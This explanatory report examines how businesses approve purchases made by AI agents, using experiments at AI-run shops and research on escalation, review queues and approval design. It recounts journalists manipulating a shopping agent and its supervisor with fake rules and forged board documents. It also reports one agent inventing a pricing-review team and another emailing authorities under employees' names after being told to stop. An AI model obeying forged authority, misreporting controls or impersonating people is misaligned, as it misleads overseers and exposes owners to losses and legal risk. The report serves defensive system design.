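The shop's finances did improve, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic credits procedures more than the supervisor, and thinks the supervisor may even have held the business back. Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering a product request, which led it to quote higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. A separate agent for custom merchandise also helped, because Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions as well, and employees had begun to tire of asking for bargains, so the before-and-after figures can't isolate the effect of any one change.

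Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The proposed contract was for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, so a rule requiring human approval only for large purchases would have missed it too.

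The shop could have enforced some of its rules without an AI supervisor. Seymour Cash told Claudius not to accept margins below 50 percent, which means charging at least twice what an item cost. A checkout program could enforce that by comparing the price with twice the cost, regardless of what the customer said.

Andon Labs reports that someone copied a staff member's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only users' names, so it couldn't tell the two profiles apart. No order went out because a person still had to make the final purchase. An AI approver that saw the same name could have made the same mistake, so the firm's software should identify people by their accounts.

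### The forged board decision

In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per order, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, describes how her colleagues gradually persuaded the first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, to break its rules. It followed the rules while only a few people were in the chat, but then almost 70 journalists gained access. One used more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a free-for-all. Another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The business had soon lost more than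 $1,000. A PlayStation costs several hundred dollars, so either the $80 limit failed or someone allowed an exception.

After a week, the newsroom got a version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a supervisor, Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash ended the giveaway, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story returned with forged documents in which a board suspended Seymour Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which accepted the decision after some discussion, and everything became free again.

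The forgery reached the supervisor through the agent that the supervisor was supposed to control. A caterer can make this harder by defining the approver's powers in settings that only a person can change. The approver should also receive the chef's message and the seller's basket directly, so that a manipulated agent can't supply all the evidence the approver sees. These measures don't help if someone forges the chef's message.

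Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because so many messages had accumulated. An approver could start afresh for each order and see only that order's documents. Anthropic told Stern that this model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers customers, so the newsroom's success may overstate how easily others could manipulate those versions. The journalists were trying hard to break the system, but a dishonest supplier would have a financial reason to try just as hard.

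### What people still did in the shops of 2026

Andon Labs later opened a shop and a café. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent managing others that handle procurement, customers and logistics, with no human decision-makers. People still did several legal and practical tasks.

At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a corporate card and a $100,000 budget. Staff at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The company also formally employs the shop's workers and steps in when needed.

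Stock purchases at Andon Market seem to need no approval. In the shop's post *On Running a Real Business*, its agent, Luna, claims that it ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards without a person approving first. It refers broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties to "the Board". Luna's account is weak evidence, because agents can invent controls. At Andon Labs' vending machines, an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b claimed that at least two members of a pricing team reviewed every price change, then made up names for the team. The catering firm should therefore have its software record approvals instead of asking the agent whether somebody approved.

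Luna also handled its staff's requests for time off. In the shop's first four months, it granted every one, including last-minute requests that left nobody to open the shop, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. By then the business was down $62,000. Rent alone would account for $30,000 of that, so the loss isn't a good measure of how well Luna buys. Still, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson concluded that businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

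*Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) describes an agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini to run Andon Café in Stockholm. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, according to Andon Labs' account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). When staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. An AI approver with a list of the kitchen's equipment might have stopped the egg order.

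Many Swedish companies asked for BankID, a digital identity that an AI system can't hold. *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Ведомости, reports that the agent Mona signed a three-year electricity contract with a company that didn't require BankID instead of looking for the cheapest supplier. Checks that require a person can lead an agent to choose sellers that don't have them. The caterer should have its agent report when it rejects a supplier because of such a check, so that a person can complete it.

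PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing authority under an employee's name and, after being told to stop, used another colleague's name. Such messages could commit a firm to something or get it into legal trouble, but an approver that checked only purchases wouldn't see them.

In September 2026, Andon Labs offered the software behind these businesses to others under the name Pion. Users can intervene at any level but don't have to, because a supervising agent keeps the other agents on task, according to the Russian technology report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026). The businesses running on Pion were still losing money.

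### Trades that nobody approved

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings without approval from a human or another AI. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each volunteer's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack, with no way to consult the people they represented.

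The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each volunteer's agent was equally likely to use Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The deals in one of the all-Opus runs were real, and the volunteers exchanged the goods. The agents in that run agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

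In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. Across all four runs, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. An Opus agent sold one broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

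The volunteers hardly noticed the difference between the two models. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The caterer's manager may therefore approve a fair-looking price without realising that a better agent would have negotiated a lower one. A stronger AI approver could help by comparing offers from several fishmongers. Telling the agent to bargain harder may not help, since aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales once the researchers accounted for sellers' asking prices.

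One volunteer's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. An AI approver with the same interview notes might well have approved the purchase, because the snowboard fitted his tastes. It would have needed a list of his possessions to catch the duplicate, which the man himself would have spotted immediately.

The volunteers were Anthropic employees trading cheap goods in a friendly market, and the researchers say the setup doesn't reflect how they think people should deploy agents. The experiment supports letting agents make small trades between willing colleagues, but it didn't test the agents against sellers who wanted to exploit them.

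### Do models know when to ask?

A firm could save the cost of a separate approver if its agent passed the right decisions to a person by itself. By the break-even rule for reviews, if asking costs c, a wrong action costs L and the person always decides correctly, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − c / L

If a review costs $4 and a wrong order costs $600, the agent should ask for approval unless it is at least 99.3 percent sure the order is right. The threshold drops to 75 percent if a mistake costs only $16.

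In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested whether language models choose well between acting on their own predictions and escalating to a person. Using records of real decisions, a model predicted outcomes such as whether hotel guests cancelled, whether lenders approved loans, whether readers judged comments toxic and which films people preferred. After each prediction, it chose whether to act on it or escalate the case.

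To separate caution from confidence, the researchers usually told the model how accurate a simple prediction was in cases of that kind. They varied this accuracy and estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half of its cases. A model with a low threshold tends to act even when it is likely to be wrong.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
|---|---|
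| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

For the last two models, the fitted line predicted escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor developer predicted the results. For example, GPT-5-mini was much more ready to act than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

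Judging by their escalation rates, the models were also overconfident in 66 percent of the combinations of model and type of case without the accuracy figure. GPT-5-mini's escalation rates implied an average accuracy of 80 percent, close to its actual 78 percent. But for individual types of case, the implied accuracy ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A model could likewise look well calibrated across all the caterer's orders and still be overconfident about fish.

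Models made better choices when told how much worse a mistake was than an escalation, especially if they could also reason for longer. When a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62 percent of the time without being told this, 64 percent when told, and 79 percent when told and allowed to reason for longer. For GPT-5-mini, the same combination raised the figure from 65 to 87 percent.

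The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure, calculate the expected cost and choose accordingly. The model chose almost perfectly, even on film preferences, which the training had left out. But when they removed the accuracy figure in tests on hotel bookings and loans, the model made one up, and the share of correct choices fell to about 84 percent. Ordinary software can do the same arithmetic without training. The caterer lacks a reliable accuracy figure for each kind of order, and can get one only by checking past orders.

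None of these tasks involved purchases, and each had only two possible predictions, whereas an order can go wrong in many ways. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also assumed fixed, known costs. Newer models may do better, but even related models differed so much that a firm would need to test a new one to find out.

### Orders an AI approver can clear

The catering firm can reasonably let an AI approve cheap purchases of non-perishable goods from known suppliers, within fixed spending limits. It should require a person's approval when a mistake could be expensive or dangerous, or when the decision depends on information missing from the records.

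| Purchase | Who should approve it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The usual $20 of napkins | A fixed rule | Nothing needs interpretation |
| $60 of another napkin brand because the usual one has run out | An AI approver | It can compare the descriptions, and a mistake wastes little |
| $150 of flour from a known supplier with reworded terms | An AI approver | It can read the new terms, and flour keeps |
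| $900 of salmon for the Friday lunch | A person, after an AI check | A wrong order could waste most of the price |
| $11 of pesto for a guest with a nut allergy | A person, after an AI check | A missed ingredient could put someone in hospital |
| A three-year electricity contract | A person | The commitment lasts long after the first payment |
| A first order from an unknown supplier | A person | The supplier may have planted misleading text |
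| A change to the spending limits or the approver's powers | A person, outside the chat | A forged request could remove every other check |

For all these orders, the AI approver can have more freedom to stop a purchase than to allow one. If it finds cashews in the pesto, it can hold the order and alert the chef. A needless alert takes a minute of the chef's time, while a wrong approval could make a guest ill. If the check finds nothing, the person should still see the ingredients and the original request, because a label that says only "approved by AI" could discourage them from looking.

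None of these experiments measured how many wrong supplier orders an AI approver catches, so the firm should test its own before relying on it. The approver could assess every order for a few weeks while the existing approval rules stay in force. The firm could also give it 60 of the deliberately wrong baskets it uses to test the manager. If the approver caught all 60, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 5 percent for errors of that kind.

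The test should include mistakes the firm's agent has actually made, since the approver is most likely to share those. An approver that uses another developer's model may share fewer of them, though two developers' models can still misread the same ambiguous message.

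## Keeping approvals from holding up deliveries

The manager needs five minutes to review the request for the wedding salmon, but may not see it for three hours. A clearer request shortens the review, but it doesn't shorten the wait if the manager is serving dinner with the phone in a coat pocket.

At a larger company, one person might review agents' orders all day. Suppose λ requests arrive in an average hour and the reviewer can handle μ. The average time from a request's arrival to the decision, including the review itself, is then

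1 / (μ − λ) hours

For a reviewer who can handle 20 requests an hour, and so spends three minutes on each, the formula gives these results.

| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Part spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 57 minutes |

The reviewer works at the same speed in every row. Going from 16 requests an hour to 19 adds 19 percent to the workload but quadruples the time each request takes. Requests come in clusters, and a reviewer who is busy 95 percent of the time has little spare time to clear them. At 20 or more requests an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

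The formula assumes one reviewer who never takes a break, requests that arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and review times that are mostly short but occasionally long (an exponential distribution). It also gives only an average, while deliveries depend on the slowest answers. If the reviewer takes requests in order of arrival, about 2 percent wait more than an hour for an answer at 16 requests an hour, and about 37 percent do at 19.

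The catering firm's manager reviews about 20 orders a week, which takes less than two hours, so the formula would predict almost no queue. The firm's delays occur because the manager is away from the phone or because requests arrive together shortly before a deadline. If the manager checks the phone every two hours, a request waits an hour on average. If 12 requests arrive at eleven on Thursday, the last review finishes at noon, just as the fishmonger's reservation ends.

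Speeding up the agent does little to shorten the average completion time when human review takes much longer than the agent's work. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) gives a formula, without measurements, in which the average completion time equals the automatic processing time plus the share of cases sent to a person multiplied by the time allowed for review. If the agent takes two minutes, the manager takes two hours and 20 percent of orders need approval, the average is 26 minutes. Doubling the agent's speed saves one minute, while halving the share of orders that need approval saves 12.

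### A faster agent can lengthen the queue

An agent that drafts orders quickly can even make the wait longer, because its mistakes take up the time of the person who checks the orders. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that handles tasks either by hand or by checking an AI system's draft. Some errors escape the check and come back as rework for the same team. The average wait before the team starts a task is

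λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here S is the human time one task takes, including any rework, E[S²] is the average of S², and ρ is the share of the team's time that is in use. Because the formula squares the times, one ten-hour task adds as much to the wait as 100 one-hour tasks.

In their main example, a task takes about an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but the check misses an error in 15 percent of drafts, and rework raises the average time per task to 51 minutes. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for AI-assisted work. The drafts shorten the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because manual work is close to overload at that rate.

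The same thing could happen in the kitchen. Suppose that ordering by phone always takes the manager 12 minutes, while reviewing the agent's order takes five. One in 20 of the agent's orders goes wrong, and sorting it out takes another two hours. The manager's average time per order falls from 12 minutes to 11. But with two orders an hour, the average wait rises from 4 minutes to 21, because other orders queue while the manager looks for replacement fish.

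Congestion also changes which drafts are worth checking. In the model, a review is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above θ / (κ × K), where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, K is the loss from an escaped error and κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. This resembles the break-even rule for approvals, except that θ includes the delay to every task in the queue. In one calculation, risky drafts became more common, the queue grew, and the threshold rose from an 11 percent chance of error to 33 percent. When risky drafts are more common, as they could be for a caterer during the week of Christmas parties, the reviewer would therefore let more of them through unchecked.

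AI drafts can let an overloaded team keep up with its work only if checking them and fixing the errors that checking misses takes less time than doing the work by hand. Enough tasks also have to go through the AI system, which means more than about 61 percent with the figures from the main example and 1.1 tasks an hour.

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their figures for illustration and simulated the task times, without collecting data from workplaces. The link between variable task times and long waits is mathematically well established, but a firm has to time its own reviews and repairs to find out how much this link matters in its workflow.

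### A reviewer who tires

The reviewer in that model checks less because time is short. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) instead simulates a reviewer who makes more mistakes as requests accumulate.

The data are 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software, and many are deliberately hard cases. Turan personally labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Every action with a score at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. That reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent.

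| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse in all three cases. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from assuming that the reviewer tires, so it is not evidence about how quickly real people tire. The labels are also debatable. Three reviewer personas, all simulated by a language model, agreed only moderately about the same actions (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

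Escalating 64 percent of orders would be too much for a caterer, because perhaps 3 percent of the catering agent's orders needed a person's attention, compared with two thirds of Turan's actions. The method is more useful to the firm, which could use the deliberately wrong baskets to measure how the manager's catch rate changes over a busy day, then choose an escalation threshold that keeps the number of requests below the point where the catch rate drops.

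Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the attacker used 50 harmless actions, a guard that escalated 88 percent of routine actions let the malicious one through 40 percent of the time. A guard that escalated 26 percent didn't let it through until there were about 100 harmless actions. A dishonest napkin seller could try something similar by changing its product descriptions every hour, so the firm should limit how many requests one supplier can trigger.

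The safest response to overload is to limit the work that reaches the reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on review time and a separate path for work that exceeds it, but notes that this path can develop its own queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires a system that exceeds its review capacity to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. During the week of the Christmas parties, the catering agent could stop restocking napkins so that the manager has time to review the fish orders.

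### Asking earlier and working while the question waits

The manager can approve a plan on Tuesday instead of a finished basket on Thursday. For the Harper wedding, the plan might be 80 kg of salmon from Harbour Fish for up to $2,500, with delivery by seven and free cancellation until noon on Thursday. Once the agent has filled the basket, ordinary software compares it with the plan and contacts the manager only if the two differ. This means the manager decides before seeing the final terms.

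Having the seller hold the goods gives approvers more time to decide. Amazon Business, Amazon's shop for organisations, keeps the prices and availability of a cart awaiting approval for seven days, including weekends (*Approving Requests*, 2025). If the approvers don't act in time, the cart is cancelled, and prices may be different if it is resubmitted. A fishmonger is unlikely to hold fish for a week, but might set aside 80 kg from Tuesday until noon on Thursday. It may charge for this, and the reservation may become a purchase if nobody cancels it. Placing a hold on the card instead would tie up $2,400 of the firm's credit without reserving any fish.

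The agent can also work on other tasks while it waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that allows this by immediately giving the agent a reference number for the pending request. Once the approver answers, a message restarts the suspended step.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study how several agents should share one person's attention. In their model, an agent that lacks a fact can search old records for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

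An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a person sooner. If it still has to calculate delivery costs, it can ask at once and calculate while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it may do better to search first. In one worked example, the person has to answer 50 percent of the time, or 75 percent once one unit of other work is added. Asking few questions is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent is well designed.

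The best order for answering questions also depends on what else is in the queue. In another example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer in the records, while task B's agent has a 10 percent chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, starting with B becomes better, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task.

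Wang and colleagues tested their method on simulated procurement. Language-model agents had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a time limit they hadn't been told. A script played the person. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, taking the other agents' questions into account cut costs by an average of 11.2 percent, though results varied widely across the ten sets of purchases. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, the method saved nothing compared with ignoring the other agents.

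These results are about missing facts, which an agent can sometimes find by itself. If the chef accepted delivery at nine for a similar wedding last month, the agent might withdraw its question about the time. But nothing in the records can replace the manager's approval of a $2,400 salmon order. While the agent waits for that approval, it can compare vans and prepare the lemon order, but it shouldn't make a van booking the firm can't cancel. If the manager refuses the salmon, some of this work will be wasted.

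### Batches, delayed orders and deputies

The manager could review several orders in one sitting before the courier's cut-off. If the last collection is at five, a manager who starts at three can review four orders in about 20 minutes and still have more than an hour to ask the chef a question. Seeing the orders together also makes it easier to spot a purchase that the agent has split into several orders. But a request that arrives just after three waits until the next day, so any that can't wait that long needs its own alert.

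Amazon Business' *Release notes* describe a page where approvers can approve or reject several orders at once, with those closest to expiry at the top. Sorting by deadline is sensible, but approving a whole batch with one click is riskier because an approver could miss an order that needs checking, such as pesto containing cashews, among routine orders for napkins. A firm could limit batch approval to orders whose goods, supplier and terms match earlier orders.

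For a routine order, the agent can announce at one o'clock that it will buy 50 kg of flour at four unless someone objects, so the order never waits for an answer. This is monitoring rather than approval, so the firm should reserve it for orders where it could tolerate a mistake. There is also a small risk that the flour sells out before four.

Alternatively, the agent could order at once and rely on the supplier's free cancellation period, but the firm should first test that cancelling works. For example, according to Procurify's help page, cancelling a purchase order in its purchasing software doesn't send a cancellation to Amazon's warehouses, so Amazon may still ship the goods and charge for them. Someone has to cancel the order on Amazon too.

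A deputy helps most when the manager is away. Amazon Business notifies all the approvers at a given level and needs an answer from only one. A second reviewer also shortens waits in a crowded queue. With 19 requests an hour, adding an equally fast reviewer to the same queue cuts the average time to a decision from an hour to about four minutes.

The deputy has to understand the orders, though, and two people may each assume that the other will answer. The catering firm could send each request to the manager first and to the bookkeeper after an hour, and let the bookkeeper approve orders of up to $1,000. The chef shouldn't approve their own requests. The owner could be the deputy for weddings, when the manager and the chef are likely to both be busy.

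### Fewer approvals and more checks afterwards

Checking a sample after delivery causes no delay. Suppose the firm picks eight of its 80 small orders at random each week and compares them with the chef's requests and the delivered goods. If 5 percent of the orders are wrong, a week's sample has about a 34 percent chance of including at least one, rising to 81 percent over four weeks. The firm loses the money on any bad order it finds this way, and most bad orders won't be in the sample. This kind of check therefore suits cheap goods and helps catch repeated mistakes, but it isn't suitable for food for a guest with an allergy.

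A good record can justify widening a standing permission, which removes approvals altogether. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends keeping each permission narrow and revocable, and either excluding riskier operations or requiring reconfirmation at set intervals. It advises against permissions that cover every future operation of a type. For the caterer, "flour from our usual mill, up to 50 kg a week" would be acceptable, but "dry goods" would be too broad.

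If the firm checks 100 flour orders against the delivered goods and finds no errors, it could raise the agent's weekly limit from 50 kg to 75 kg, provided there is room to store the extra flour. If the agent later orders the wrong flour, its flour orders go back to the manager for approval until someone finds the cause. If the agent misread the request, it might make the same mistake with any product, so the firm would have to tighten all the agent's permissions. If the mill mislabelled a sack, the firm has no reason to restrict the agent.

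Some decisions are also worth keeping for people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this to maintain reviewers' skills. A manager who hasn't chosen a fishmonger for a year may not recognise a bad offer.

### When nobody answers

Every approval request needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if no one responds in time. AWS recommends sending the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe option, which usually means blocking the operation. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, is stricter and never treats an expired request as approved.

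Waiting for approval is a sensible default for deleting a database, but it can keep the food for a wedding from arriving in time. Let p be the chance that the order is wrong, L the loss if a wrong order goes ahead, and G the loss if a correct order doesn't. The expected loss is p × L if the agent proceeds without an answer and (1 − p) × G if it cancels.

For the wedding salmon, suppose p is 3 percent, a wrong order costs $2,200 and replacement fish costs an extra $600. Proceeding then costs $66 on average and cancelling costs $582. For $900 of smoked salmon from an unknown website, p might be 20 percent, a wrong order might cost the full price, and ordering from the usual supplier instead might cost $30 more. Proceeding then costs $180 on average and cancelling costs $24, so the default should be to proceed with the first order and cancel the second.

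The firm can follow *ZeroGate*'s rule and still get its fish if the manager decides in advance what the agent should do when nobody answers. On Tuesday, the manager might authorize the agent to buy the wedding salmon if the client has confirmed the wedding, the basket matches the chef's message and nobody has answered by 11:30 on Thursday. Because this is a standing permission with conditions, the agent isn't treating silence as consent. If the basket differs from the message, the 3 percent estimate no longer applies and the agent should keep trying to reach someone.

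| Order | If nobody answers by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Wedding salmon that matches the request | Buy it, if the manager agreed to this in advance |
| Refrigerated van for the wedding | Book one with free cancellation, under a similar agreement |
| $800 of tinned tomatoes | Wait, and ask again tomorrow |
| First order from an unknown supplier | Cancel, and tell the chef |
| Pesto for a guest with a nut allergy | Don't buy it, and phone the chef |

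The deadline must also leave time to act. For the salmon, the agent could ask the manager on Wednesday morning, send a reminder that afternoon and contact the deputy at nine on Thursday. A phone call at eleven would leave half an hour to decide and another half hour to deal with a failed payment before noon.

### From an approval to a safe order

Before the manager answers, the price of salmon may rise or the fishmonger may sell out. The agent's program may also restart, so the software has to save the request somewhere more durable than the agent's memory.

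*Agent-First Tool API* describes saving the tool's name, inputs and risk assessment in a snapshot, then resuming from it so the details don't change. In a similar method from AWS's guide, the workflow pauses and issues a token, which the approval app returns with the answer. Keeping the program running during the wait can fail. On one AWS service, a session that stops responding to health checks while it waits for a reviewer ends after 15 minutes. Older purchasing systems can lose requests too. Austin Community College's *Amazon Punchout* tells staff that an order may get "lost" between Amazon and the college's own system and have to be entered again.

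The restored order also needs a fresh check of its price, stock, delivery time and supplier. *Faramesh* (2026) describes another control system for agents, which records a person's approval and then evaluates the action again under the current rules before allowing it. If the firm blocked Harbour Fish on Wednesday night over a food safety problem, an approval from Wednesday morning wouldn't let the order through.

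A strict check can also cause delays. If the price of the salmon rises from $2,400 to $2,406 while the manager is reading the request, the $6 difference doesn't justify a new approval, and the price could change again before the manager gives one. The original request should therefore state a tolerance, such as "up to $2,450". A change to the fish or delivery date should still require the manager's approval.

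*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the approval part of the transaction. In many systems, a person approves an action in one program and the agent acts through another, which nothing forces to check for the approval. In the paper's design, the software writes each decision and the evidence the reviewer saw to a ledger that it can add to but not alter. A separate component, the adapter, holds the credential needed to act. For the caterer, the adapter would hold the card or the login for the fishmonger's site, and the agent would have neither.

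Before placing the order, the adapter checks four conditions:

- The workflow went through the right kind of approval step. A bookkeeper's approval wouldn't count for a $2,400 order that needs the manager.
- The approver decided under the same version of the firm's rules, and from the same ledger records, that the software fixed when the transaction began.
- The order is the one the manager approved. The ledger contains a fingerprint of the basket, so changing 80 kg to 60 would block the purchase. If the manager edits the basket, the ledger records the original, the change and the result.
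- If the software reused an earlier approval or applied an automatic rule, that reuse or rule was valid for this order.

AP2's mandates also contain a fingerprint of the basket, but they show outside companies what the user authorised, whereas the adapter enforces the firm's own procedure before an order reaches the fishmonger. To allow the price tolerance, the firm would have to include the maximum price in what the manager approves and have the adapter check the final price against it. These checks don't protect the firm if the agent can find the card number in an old email, or if the manager approves an order for the wrong fish.

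If a seller's confirmation gets lost, the buyer may pay twice. Suppose the adapter sends the order, Harbour Fish accepts it, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the adapter then sends the order again as a new one, the firm may receive both, a total of 160 kg of salmon. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, a retry carries the same idempotency key as the first order, a unique code derived from the approval record. A seller's system that supports these keys recognises the repeat and doesn't create another order. A fishmonger with a simple web form won't support them, so the software should check the fishmonger's order history for the first order and alert a person if it can't determine whether the order went through.

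In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that each approval should work only once. Their system marks an approval as used just before the action starts, and it stays used even if the program crashes. This prevents duplicate orders, but a crash between marking the approval and placing the order could leave the fish unordered with no usable approval, so the software has to alert someone.

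Their system also compares what an action changed with what the person approved. For example, marking an invoice as paid might automatically send a notification that nobody approved. Where possible, the system checks the changes before making them permanent. In tests on 206 public business tasks, it allowed every correct action and stopped every incorrect one the researchers introduced. It can undo changes in a database the firm controls, but it can't take back an order already sent to a supplier.

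The evidence for guarded commits is more limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 records of past code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. None involved a purchase, and the researchers didn't compare the design with a working approval system. The replay did show that reusing approvals can be risky. For translations, reusing decisions only when the source text and other recorded details matched exactly would have avoided 16.8 percent of reviews, but 5.3 percent of all outcomes would have differed from the human reviewers' decisions. Adding an automatic rule for short, apparently low-risk passages would have avoided another 8.2 percent of reviews, but people had decided differently in about 63 percent of those extra cases. A caterer that wants to skip approval for "small, low-risk orders" should first test its rule on past orders.

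### Does the checkpoint earn its place?

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its policy states. It suggests measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a request, and whether they catch planted errors. The catering firm also needs to know how the checkpoint affects its deliveries. Its records after 13 weeks might look like this invented example.

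| Measure | Fish | Dry goods |
|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed | 100 | 160 |
| Errors caught | 4, saving $2,400 | 1, saving $100 |
| Wrong orders approved, found later | 2 | 3 |
| Good orders refused | 2, costing $200 | 3, costing $300 |
| Cost of review time | $400 | $640 |
| Median wait for an answer | 40 minutes | 3 hours |
| Deliveries missed because of the wait | 1, costing $300 | 1, costing $300 |
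| Net result | $1,500 gained | $1,140 lost |

The firm should keep reviewing fish orders. For dry goods, it should try a wider standing permission and audit a sample of the orders. The result for fish is less certain than it looks because it depends on only four errors. If the manager had caught just one of them, saving $600, the checkpoint would have cost $300 more than it saved. Several quarters of records would give a more reliable result.

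The firm should look at its longest waits as well as the median, because half the fish requests might get an answer within 40 minutes while five wait overnight. To help identify which deliveries were missed because of slow approvals, the software can record when each request arrived, when the manager opened and answered it, and when the supplier stopped taking orders. The firm should blame the approval if the request arrived in time but the answer came after the supplier's cutoff, but not if the delivery failed for another reason, such as a van breakdown.

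If the manager catches no real errors in a quarter, the firm should check how many of the deliberately wrong baskets the manager caught. If the manager caught nine out of ten, the agent has probably improved, and the firm can consider a higher approval threshold. If the manager caught only two out of ten, the review is delaying orders while preventing few errors, and the firm should improve the requests, reduce their number or find another reviewer.
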